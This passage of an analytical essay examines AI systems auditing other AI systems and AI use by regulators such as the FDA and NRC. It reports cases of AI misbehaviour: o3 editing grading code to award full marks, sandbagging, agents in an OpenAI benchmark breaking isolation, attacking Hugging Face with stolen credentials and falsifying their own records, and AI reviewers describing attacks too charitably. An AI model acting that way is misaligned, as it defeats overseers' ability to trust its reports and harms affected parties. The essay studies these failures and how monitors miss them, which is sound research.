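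Model cards may also have been the hardest category because the rules left more room for interpretation. Checking whether a purchase had the required signature is easier than judging whether a weakness is serious or a disclosure is adequate. Reviews of AI systems involve many such judgments.

Krishnan suggests that an auditor that has objected to a missing fact should not approve until it receives evidence of that fact or explains why the fact is no longer necessary. He acknowledges that a strict rule would prevent an AI auditor from changing its mind for good reasons after hearing the same facts analysed differently, as people often do.

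His experiment can't show how often that would matter, because refusal was the right verdict in every case. An auditor that ignored all responses would have scored perfectly. A fuller test would include cases in which the actor correctly explained why the auditor's first objection was mistaken. It might show that the reminder made auditors more stubborn as well as more careful.

An audited agent can also present its side without a formal right of reply, because the transcript includes the agent's account of what it was doing. While investigating an incident involving OpenAI's agents, METR noticed that the model it used to read transcripts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

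### Background material that changes the findings

In some audits, AI creates the evidence as well as judging it. Petri, a widely used auditing tool, works much like Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1. An auditor model stages a situation for the audited system, and a separate judge scores the session. The score depends partly on how well the auditor creates situations in which bad behaviour appears.

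In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether background material changes this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in sessions involving coding tasks, which made four pairings. Some auditors received no extra material, others received an open-source codebase to make their scenarios more realistic, and others received transcripts of how the audited system had behaved on a related benchmark. Each pairing had about 20 sessions with each kind of material, and three AI judges scored the sessions from 1 to 10.

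The material greatly changed scores for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on coding tasks that had no honest solution. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the codebase lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3 for one audited system and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were already close to the minimum, so the codebase could lower them only slightly. Transcripts raised the scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

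If an evaluator had decided in advance to fail any system that averaged more than 3, both systems audited by Grok 4.5 would have failed without the codebase and passed with it. The systems were the same, and nobody had given the judges false information. This is a practical version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which the person who designs the test can change the verdict without lying. A developer might supply a codebase to make an audit realistic and receive a better score as a side effect.

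It isn't clear which score is closer to the truth, because Slater and colleagues had no independent record of how often these systems cheat in real work. The codebase may have tied the auditor to an unsuitable scenario, so that it missed cheating that would occur elsewhere. Alternatively, the audited systems may cheat less in realistic projects than in toy problems, which would make the lower score a better guide to ordinary use.

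The cause of the rise in scores is clearer. The auditors that received transcripts also received the abstract of the benchmark paper, which explained how the benchmark tempts models to cheat. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, it produced most of the increase. The auditors apparently learned more from the abstract than from records of the audited system's past behaviour.

Slater and colleagues also repeated the experiment with scenarios from an earlier study, which described reward hacking in different terms. A library of codebases lowered scores in three of the four pairings, but the transcripts no longer raised them. When they used the earlier study's yes-or-no scoring, neither effect was statistically significant. They found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. The results show that an audit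 score can change greatly with settings that a reader of the final report might not notice, but they don't support a general rule that codebases make audits more lenient.

The choice of auditor was one such setting. The two auditors disagreed widely about how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful instructions. The background material could even determine whether an audit took place. In the tests of harmful compliance, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk only when it had no codebase, so Slater and colleagues had to leave its sessions out of that analysis.

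### How many alarms are true?

An unbiased auditor can still make too many mistakes to be useful. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured the accuracy of AI auditors on transcripts that METR had collected from AI agents working on software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, and these labels served as the ground truth.

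Hall and Thompson tested two auditors from METR's original study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). An auditor can catch more misbehaviour by flagging transcripts on weaker evidence, but it will also raise more false alarms, so Hall and Thompson compared the auditors at a setting where each flagged 5% of innocent transcripts. At that setting, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance on a test).

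In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to write a system for solving programming problems. It discovered that its system shared some code with the grading program, and changed that code so that every submission would receive full marks. It also explained the trick in its written reasoning, which made the auditors' job easier.

The sandbagging cases were more artificial. Researchers typically produce them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces, so the 80% figure may not apply to it.

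When misbehaviour is rare, a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging and the auditor catches 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 transcripts, or 495. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, about 14%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the auditor catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest,

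share of alarms that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With the same auditor, 64% of alarms would be true if 10% of transcripts contained misbehaviour, but fewer than 2% would be true if 0.1% did. If 1% of transcripts contained misbehaviour, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half the alarms to be true, assuming the auditor still caught the same share of sandbagging.

Developers can use a stricter setting. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes on one family of coding tasks, so its false alarm rate there can't have been much higher. This low rate keeps the number of alarms manageable, but it doesn't show how much cheating the monitor missed.

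A second auditor could also check every alarm. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 64 of the 80 true alarms and only about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 72% of the remaining alarms would then be true, though the two auditors together would catch only 64% of the sandbagging. If the second auditor made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would confirm all 575 alarms and would not help. The benefit therefore depends on the kind of overlap in mistakes that CAPA measures.

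Hall and Thompson conclude that current AI auditors are unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second task is easier because an evaluator who knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them:

estimated prevalence = (share of transcripts flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts. The estimate is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 1%, which is correct even though nobody knows which flags are true.

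The correction works only if the error rates are the same for the transcripts under review as for the labelled ones. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model faithfully audits others from the same company, and a small bias in favour of related models could have a large effect. Suppose the auditor catches 75% of related models' sandbagging instead of 80%, and wrongly flags 4% of their innocent transcripts instead of 5%. It would then flag 4.7% of the transcripts in the example. An evaluator who used the original error rates would calculate a prevalence slightly below zero and conclude that the system never sandbagged.

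## Case reports from developers and outside investigators

Hall and Thompson could count their auditors' mistakes because people had already labelled some of the transcripts. Developers preparing a release and investigators arriving after an incident rarely have such labels, and they depend on AI to help them find the right verdict. In 2026, Anthropic and METR each published an account of doing this under time pressure.

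### A model that helped repair its own tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it disclosed that its staff had used the model "extensively" to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Evaluation infrastructure is the software that sets up each test, runs the model on it and records the score. The staff worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read, write and run programs.

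The company used scores from this software to help decide which safeguards the model needed. Three specialist teams summarised their findings in a report, a fourth team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. An error in the software could have affected the judgments of all these people.

Anthropic identified the risk that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure its capabilities. It added that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

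A model that repairs its own evaluation can change the result without any malice. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30, and loses the other 10 because the test machine crashes. An engineer asks the model to deal with the crashes. If its fix counts them as failures, it scores 60%, and if the fix excludes them, it scores 67%. Both choices are defensible, but only the second clears a 65% threshold, and a busy engineer might accept whichever one the model wrote.

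Anthropic did not consider the risk significant because it thought that models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. These reasons apply to deliberate tampering but not to an honest mistake with the crashed runs.

The second reason is also partly circular. If Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals and had interfered with its tests, Anthropic would still have expected a clean result. Suppose Anthropic initially put the chance of such goals at 2%, and that sound tests would detect them 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the chance to 0.4%. But if a model with dangerous goals could use its access to cut the detection rate to 20%, the same result would lower the chance only to 1.6%. Nearly all the reassurance would have to come from the low initial estimate,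 which is Anthropic's first reason.

The objection has limited force because the disclosure is about software that measures capabilities. Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals also came from employees' experience using it, a review of its training data, studies of its internal states and tests by outside organisations. Changes to test code could hardly have distorted all of this evidence.

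Some of this other evidence was thin, though. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wrote that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had only three working days with an early version of the model. Apollo Research made no formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, and there wasn't time to work around this. At Anthropic, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and researchers checked its responses on the transcripts it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic conceded that they could easily have missed a subtle, unspoken kind.

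The scores give some evidence against broad tampering. A model trying to avoid stricter safeguards would probably score poorly on dangerous tasks, but Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one cybersecurity benchmark and 66% on another, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cybersecurity tests could no longer track progress. A more careful model might lower only the scores that mattered. Mowshowitz was suspicious because Opus 4.6 had improved on harmless biology tests, including one where it scored 60% against its predecessor's 52%, but hardly at all on the dangerous ones. It was also slightly less helpful than its predecessor in a trial with human participants. Repairs to test software probably don't explain that result, since people carried out the tasks.

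Automated tests could no longer rule out the higher risk tier for AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Initially, however, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Mowshowitz wondered whether the contact had mainly reminded them how much depended on their answers. Asking about inconsistent answers is reasonable, but following up only with people on one side of a survey can only move the result towards the other side.

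Anthropic later found small errors in Opus 4.6's published scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. An improved detector showed that the model had reached three more of its answers in unintended ways, and that a version using several cooperating agents had done so 11 times. Anthropic marked the three answers wrong and reran the 11 problems with the leaks removed, and the agents solved eight. Each score fell by 0.24 points. The errors may be unrelated to the model's debugging work, but they raised its scores and were not found until after its release.

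### What changed in later releases

In February, Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations. Five days after the release, it published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6. It had promised the report so that compliance with its safety policy would not depend on difficult, subjective judgments of what a model can do. This helps if the capability scores are wrong, because the report assesses what harm the model could cause even if it had crossed the threshold.

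By May, older models had a large part in reviewing new ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier and that catastrophic risk remained low. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, had summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well it followed Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The two investigators in about 2,600 audit sessions were a variant of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training and Claude Mythos Preview, which also reviewed a near-final draft of the system card.

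Opus 4.7, the older model, has no release of its own at stake when it reviews Opus 4.8, but it may have the same blind spots because the two models come from the same family and had similar training. If both treat a certain shortcut as normal, Opus 4.8 will take it and Opus 4.7 will leave it out of the summary, so anyone who reads only the summary will not learn of it. Agreement between the two models may therefore show only that Claude models make similar judgments.

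Anthropic acknowledged that the constitution scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases. It did not expect a large effect because its graders had shown little bias in the label-change test. However, that test can't detect errors that the two models share. Mowshowitz had already objected to the version of the test used for Opus 4.6, because a grader that could recognise Claude's work without a label might favour it whatever the label said.

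The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, provided some check on this by also evaluating Opus 4.8, though on fewer scenarios than Anthropic. Mythos Preview's review found the draft mostly accurate but recommended that Anthropic acknowledge that no evaluation had tested whether the model was gaming its own training. A reviewer from the same model family can therefore find a real gap, though it can't be relied on to find them all.

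For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also added two routes to harm that its April report on Mythos Preview had not listed: undermining research at other AI companies and undermining the decisions of major governments. The second could include a regulator's decision. Anthropic discounted both, largely because it saw no general tendency towards such behaviour, a finding that again relies on its alignment tests.

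Older models are usually less capable, so a developer may have to choose between an older checker that misses things and a newer one that is more similar to the model under review.

In September, Anthropic kept its misalignment risk rating at low for Claude Opus 5.5 and reported that outside test findings were consistent with its conclusion that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers. For Mythos 5.2 in November, as cheema describes, an AI investigator also examined the model's internal states, and an AI judge then scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. Internal evidence is attractive because a model may have less control over it than over its words, but it is a less independent check when another Claude model interprets it.

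None of these changes directly addresses the problem Anthropic disclosed in February. An older model that reads transcripts can't detect that a software fix discarded ten crashed runs before the transcripts reached the model.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The second case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. An agent completes a task by exploiting one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI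 models and datasets.

Most of the attackers were trying to get information about their grader. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had worked out how to generate the hidden data without using the specified flaw, but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject the answer. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

Some agents experimented with falsifying their own records. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The entries were all small trials and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to detect.

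METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compared the volume to 10,000 novels. The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free.

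GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, did most of this analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people, tampering with records or trying to alert humans. For each kind, it went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked further into some transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions.

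The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many of the original messages and parts of many transcripts, but an AI agent had usually picked out those parts. The agents therefore influenced which events the investigators considered as well as how they understood them.

Small changes in a search could greatly change its results. A strict search found clear interest in tampering with transcripts among at least 20% of the agents. Earlier, looser searches, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, found about 50%.

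### An attack described too charitably

METR found that when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed an agent's transcript, it often accepted the agent's point of view without question. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft contribution to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as a routine technical test. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive, which METR considered substantially misleading.

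METR then asked another AI analyst to review the episode. It replied that the first analyst might have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from the board and, as far as it knew, might also have had the repository owner's permission. The "board" was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job. He reported that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", the slang word for low-quality AI output.

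METR saw no straightforward lie in either account and had no specific evidence that the analysts had played down the deception on purpose. It did not establish why the analysts were so charitable. One possibility is that a transcript presents nearly every action alongside the agent's own justification, so any model that reads millions of words of this may begin to accept the agent's assumptions. Another is that GPT-5.6 Sol shared the attackers' assumptions because it was trained similarly. A model from a different company might avoid the second problem but would still face the first.

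A charitable reading can also be correct. Another agent described one option as "less suspicious", which could suggest that it wanted to deceive people. An AI analyst argued that, in context, the agent was worried about an automated filter. METR included the episode among possible attempts to avoid human detection and gave the analyst's objection in a footnote, so readers could weigh both.

METR stated three limits of its AI-assisted analysis:

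- **Undetected errors.** One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expected that other errors remained.
- **Biased impressions.** The analysts chose and summarised many of the episodes, so their biases probably affected what the investigators themselves came to think. They may have made the attackers' motives look better than they were, or exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was.
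- **Possible deception.** GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in conduct it knew to be unwanted, and METR worried that reading about this might make it more inclined to collude. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

These limits affect some findings much more than others. METR tested whether it had nearly all the relevant transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and having an AI agent look for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that sent the message in 93 cases and probably identified the author in six more. Each match points to a specific entry that a person can check, and OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of the test on a larger sample.

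Findings about motives are less certain. METR's searches suggested that the agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding their actions from people. But an AI analyst that sided with the attackers would probably report this even if it were false. An early search for deception also missed the falsified records, which METR found only through follow-up work on its third visit.

### What an unaided team could have done

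METR defended its use of AI by saying that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without it in the time available. A rough calculation supports this. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens. In six days, three people could read just under 3 million tokens, or about three transcripts of a million tokens each. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them longer than a million tokens.

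Without AI, the three investigators could have searched for keywords or concentrated on the message board, but they would have seen far less of the evidence. METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and produced a better-calibrated account. The AI-assisted investigation may therefore have been worse than a long human one but much better than anything three people could have done alone in six days.

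Nobody carried out either alternative, so the influence effect in this case is unknown. The episode with the malicious contribution shows that, in a real investigation, an AI reviewer can give a misleading account of an attack and that asking a second AI reviewer can make the account worse. It doesn't show how often this happened or whether it changed any of METR's conclusions.

The errors METR caught are a poor basis for estimating how many it missed. Suppose investigators check a tenth of an AI system's summaries and find eight misleading ones. If they chose that tenth at random, they should expect about 72 more in the unchecked summaries. If they checked the most doubtful summaries first, they may already have found nearly all of them. METR checked as much as it could, often with material that was hard to interpret, so readers can't safely assume either that it checked at random or that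 it checked the most doubtful material first.

The Opus 4.6 disclosure establishes that a model had the opportunity to affect its own evaluation, but not that it changed any score. To find out, someone would have to compare the results with those from software the model had never touched.

These two cases are also a poor basis for estimating how common such problems are. They are public because Anthropic chose to describe its own practice and OpenAI gave outside investigators access. A company that reports nothing may have used AI more carefully, or it may have had similar problems and not disclosed them.

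### OpenAI's control over the investigation

People at OpenAI also shaped METR's findings by setting the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreeing on seven questions with the investigators. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct.

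The agreement excluded several questions that matter at least as much for judging OpenAI as those it covered. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked.

OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search,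 and METR learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying records.

The selection of transcripts was shown to have changed METR's findings, but nobody has yet shown that the AI analysts' bias did. OpenAI helped correct the selection problem by confirming METR's estimate that much of the activity was missing, inviting the investigators back twice and raising their processing limits tenfold. METR thought this access had greatly strengthened its report.

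Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Outsiders therefore have less original text for checking whether the reasoning was read too charitably.

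OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment, but it depends on good working relationships with AI companies. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive claims. Comparing the drafts could show what changed after OpenAI's comments, but not what the investigators chose to leave out of the first draft.

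## What is known about AI use by regulators and audit firms

METR described the errors in its AI-assisted investigation in unusual detail. Regulators and audit firms usually disclose which AI tools they use and why, but they say much less about mistakes. As of December 2026, there is no documented case of an AI tool swaying a regulator's decision to approve or refuse something. This is weak reassurance, because such a case would normally come to light only if someone compared decisions made with and without the tool, and no regulator is known to have published that comparison.

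### The FDA's assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices can go on sale, gave its staff an assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Elsa uses a large language model to read, write and summarise documents. At the launch, the FDA said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose high-priority targets for inspection. In April 2026 the US health secretary told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

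Staff complained about errors within weeks of the launch. Three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI at the time, acknowledged the problem. Another employee complained that the extra vigilance Elsa required wasted time. Futurism also reports that, according to staff, Elsa couldn't really help with drug approvals because it had no access to the relevant documents. That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's account of faster evaluations, but if the staff were right, the early version had little opportunity to affect approvals.

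An invented study is the easiest of these errors to catch, because a reviewer who searches for it will find nothing. If the study exists but is misrepresented, the reviewer has to read it to notice. If a summary leaves out an important study, nothing in the summary prompts the reviewer to look for it.

Omissions became a bigger concern in May 2026, when the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of data. Staff had previously chosen which documents to upload. Now, Walsh said, "Elsa sits on top of our data". *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who could search earlier submissions, clearances of similar devices, trial results and injury reports all at once. If the search missed a group of injury reports because they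 used an older product name, the reviewer would see a cleaner safety record and might have no reason to doubt it.

The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analytic processes and use of outputs. It gave no figures on how often they find errors or change a conclusion. Complete verification would use up much of the time Elsa is supposed to save. For example, a reviewer who uses a summary to finish in two hours a file that takes ten hours to read has probably not read the whole file.

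The FDA's capacity to check AI output has also been unstable. Athni notes that the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, and warns that reviewers who rely on AI for analysis may lose the ability to spot its errors. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the chief AI officer, the acting chief information officer and the commissioner who championed Elsa have all left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a priority, and the agency had already announced plans for AI agents to support reviews of products before they go on sale. But in July it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency.

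### Nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has an internal chatbot called SimplifAI, one of only two AI uses that the agency listed as deployed, according to FedScoop. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* (Nakanishi) describes versions of it for project managers and technical reviewers who handle requests to run an existing reactor at higher power. These versions use selected documents and prewritten prompts, which the NRC hopes will make the output reliable and easy to trace. Prewritten prompts reduce the risk that a reviewer will ask a leading question, but a badly worded prompt or a gap in the documents can affect every review that uses them.

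The NRC says AI does not substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation. The benefit it reports is speed. In June its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said AI was shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. A review might finish early because the tool found the right document quickly or because the reviewer asked fewer questions, and the number of months saved does not show which. No public report links SimplifAI to a mistaken licensing decision, but no published measurement rules one out. The agency's inspector general (NRC OIG) lists planning for AI and assessing its impact among the NRC's main management challenges.

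AI is also starting to write the documents that the NRC reviews. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a trial in which the US Department of Energy, the company Everstar, two national laboratories and Microsoft used AI to produce a licensing document for a generic gas-cooled reactor. The department intends AI to write first drafts so that experts can concentrate on refining and reviewing them. A spokesperson told the American Nuclear Society that the tool was good at finding missing or inconsistent information that several rounds of human review might miss. However, it needed to improve at telling a safety limit from an operating range, which matters in a licence because a reactor normally runs within its operating range and must not go beyond its safety limits.

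The Department of Energy also plans to have an AI agent check these drafts against NRC guidance before submission. One AI system could then write a document, a second could check it, and the regulator's assistant could summarise it. The human reviewer might see two favourable AI checks, but the second would add little if both systems missed the same errors.

### Inspections and enforcement

Some agencies use AI to prepare inspection reports or decide where to inspect. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat in its audits of health facilities. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the tool reviews interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and inspectors' physical observations. This is closer to METR's use of AI than a licensing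 chatbot is, because the tool helps turn raw evidence into findings. There is no public record of an error in these audits or of any measurement of the tool's effect on their conclusions.

*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a federal advisory body, gives two examples of AI that helps regulators decide what to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission used machine learning to find suspicious filings and possible insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with automated selection of facilities for inspection. Mistakes by such tools can be especially hard to find. If a tool wrongly gives a polluting factory a low risk score, no inspector visits, so no inspection report contradicts the score.

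Karanicolas thinks it is not enough to put a person in charge of automated decisions, because human review "is not always meaningful". He recommends that agencies evaluate these systems after a pilot and retire those that fail.

### What audit firms measure

Financial auditors check companies' accounts, not AI systems, but they have used automated tools for years to reach formal opinions. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its first guidance on AI in audits, along with a review of how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools.

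The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before deploying it, though some had no written policy, and some older tools had never been through the formal process. None of the firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that tracked a tool's use mainly counted how many teams used it, typically for licensing purposes.

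A tool can pass its tests and still make audits worse. Suppose an auditor working alone finds 80% of the false entries in a company's books, and a tool finds 70%. If the auditor searches as carefully as before and the two make independent mistakes, together they will find 94%. If the auditor checks only what the tool flags, together they will find at most 70%, fewer than the auditor alone. Testing the tool by itself before deployment would give 70% in both cases, so to see the difference the firm would have to measure how many false entries auditors find when they use it.

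The review describes how the firms worked in 2024, based on their answers to an information request and later meetings with the FRC. Some had begun using machine learning to search for unusual transactions, but they used generative AI only for chatbots and other productivity tools. They accepted that their approval processes might not cover risks specific to AI and were planning changes. The finding therefore can't show what the firms measure now or how language models affect their audit opinions.

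Firms may also miss changes to their tools. They typically reapproved a tool only after it had changed, and generally relied on the person responsible for it to spot the change. Changes are harder to notice in a language model that a supplier can update remotely. A small update could alter the model's summaries without anyone at the firm realising that the tool needed retesting, whereas a complete change of supplier, such as the FDA's move from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, is obvious.

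The FRC itself used AI to convert the review into a web page. The regulator warns readers that nobody has checked the conversion and refers them to the original.

### When the supplier has a stake in the verdict

An AI tool's errors are more worrying when they could benefit its supplier. Microsoft has little to gain from a favourable report on a veterans' hospital. The FDA is closer to a conflict of interest. Its AI tool, Elsa, runs on Google's model and cloud service, and Google has sought FDA clearance for health features on its watches. A reviewer could therefore use a Google model to assess a Google product, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

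Nuclear licensing could produce a similar conflict. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that AI companies are investing directly in nuclear firms that they hope will power their data centres. If such a company also supplied the model behind a licensing tool, it would have an interest in the licensing decision. The clearest actual example is from outside government, where METR used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents.

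Research on regulatory capture helps explain why such dependence matters. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can also happen through information. A regulator often needs facts that only the regulated company has, such as the results of a drug trial, and may lack the staff to check them. The company decides what to emphasise, and over time the regulator may come to see the subject as the company does. In 2010 the law scholar Wendy Wagner used the term *information capture* for a related problem, in which companies gain influence by submitting more technical material than an agency or its critics can process.

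An AI assistant could help with the problem Wagner described because it can read everything a company submits, but it also makes the agency dependent on the assistant's supplier as well as on the company. The agency usually can't inspect the model's internal workings or training data. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked auditors to find it. Only auditors with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The team that failed could only ask the model questions, which is the access an agency has with a commercial subscription.

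The comparison with information capture is only partly convincing. A drug company may be the sole source of its trial data, but several companies sell capable language models, and the FDA has already changed supplier once. Reviewers also still have the original documents. In most reviews, the AI supplier has no interest in the outcome, so the model's mistakes are as likely to hurt an applicant as to help it. These protections are weaker if staff no longer read the originals or if rival models make the same mistakes. They are weakest when an agency reviews its own AI supplier, as an agency that evaluates AI might.

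Another difference is intent. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss reserve the word "capture" for cases in which an industry deliberately turns regulation away from the public interest. A purchased model that happened to be lenient towards its developer wouldn't qualify, though it could give an agency the same lasting bias and cause the public the same harm. No known published study has tested whether a purchased model has this effect on an agency.

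The government could also influence its AI suppliers. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the US executive branch evaluates advanced models while also buying them, controlling export licences for the chips that AI companies need, and deciding whether to bring antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A company might bias its models in the administration's favour to win contracts or faster approval, even if no official asked it to. Staff across the government, including congressional staff, would then get slightly slanted research and first drafts.

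Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team to test for such loyalties. Their argument is based on incentives, and they give no example of an AI company that has biased a model in this way.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, reverse or stop what the system does. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

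Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system informs or recommends a human decision. This is a modest requirement, given how many experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in experiments. A developer could provide a warning, a training course and an override button, and overseers might still approve nearly everything. Article 14 sets no error rate for overseers and doesn't require anyone to measure one, though someone could argue that such oversight is ineffective and therefore breaks the law.

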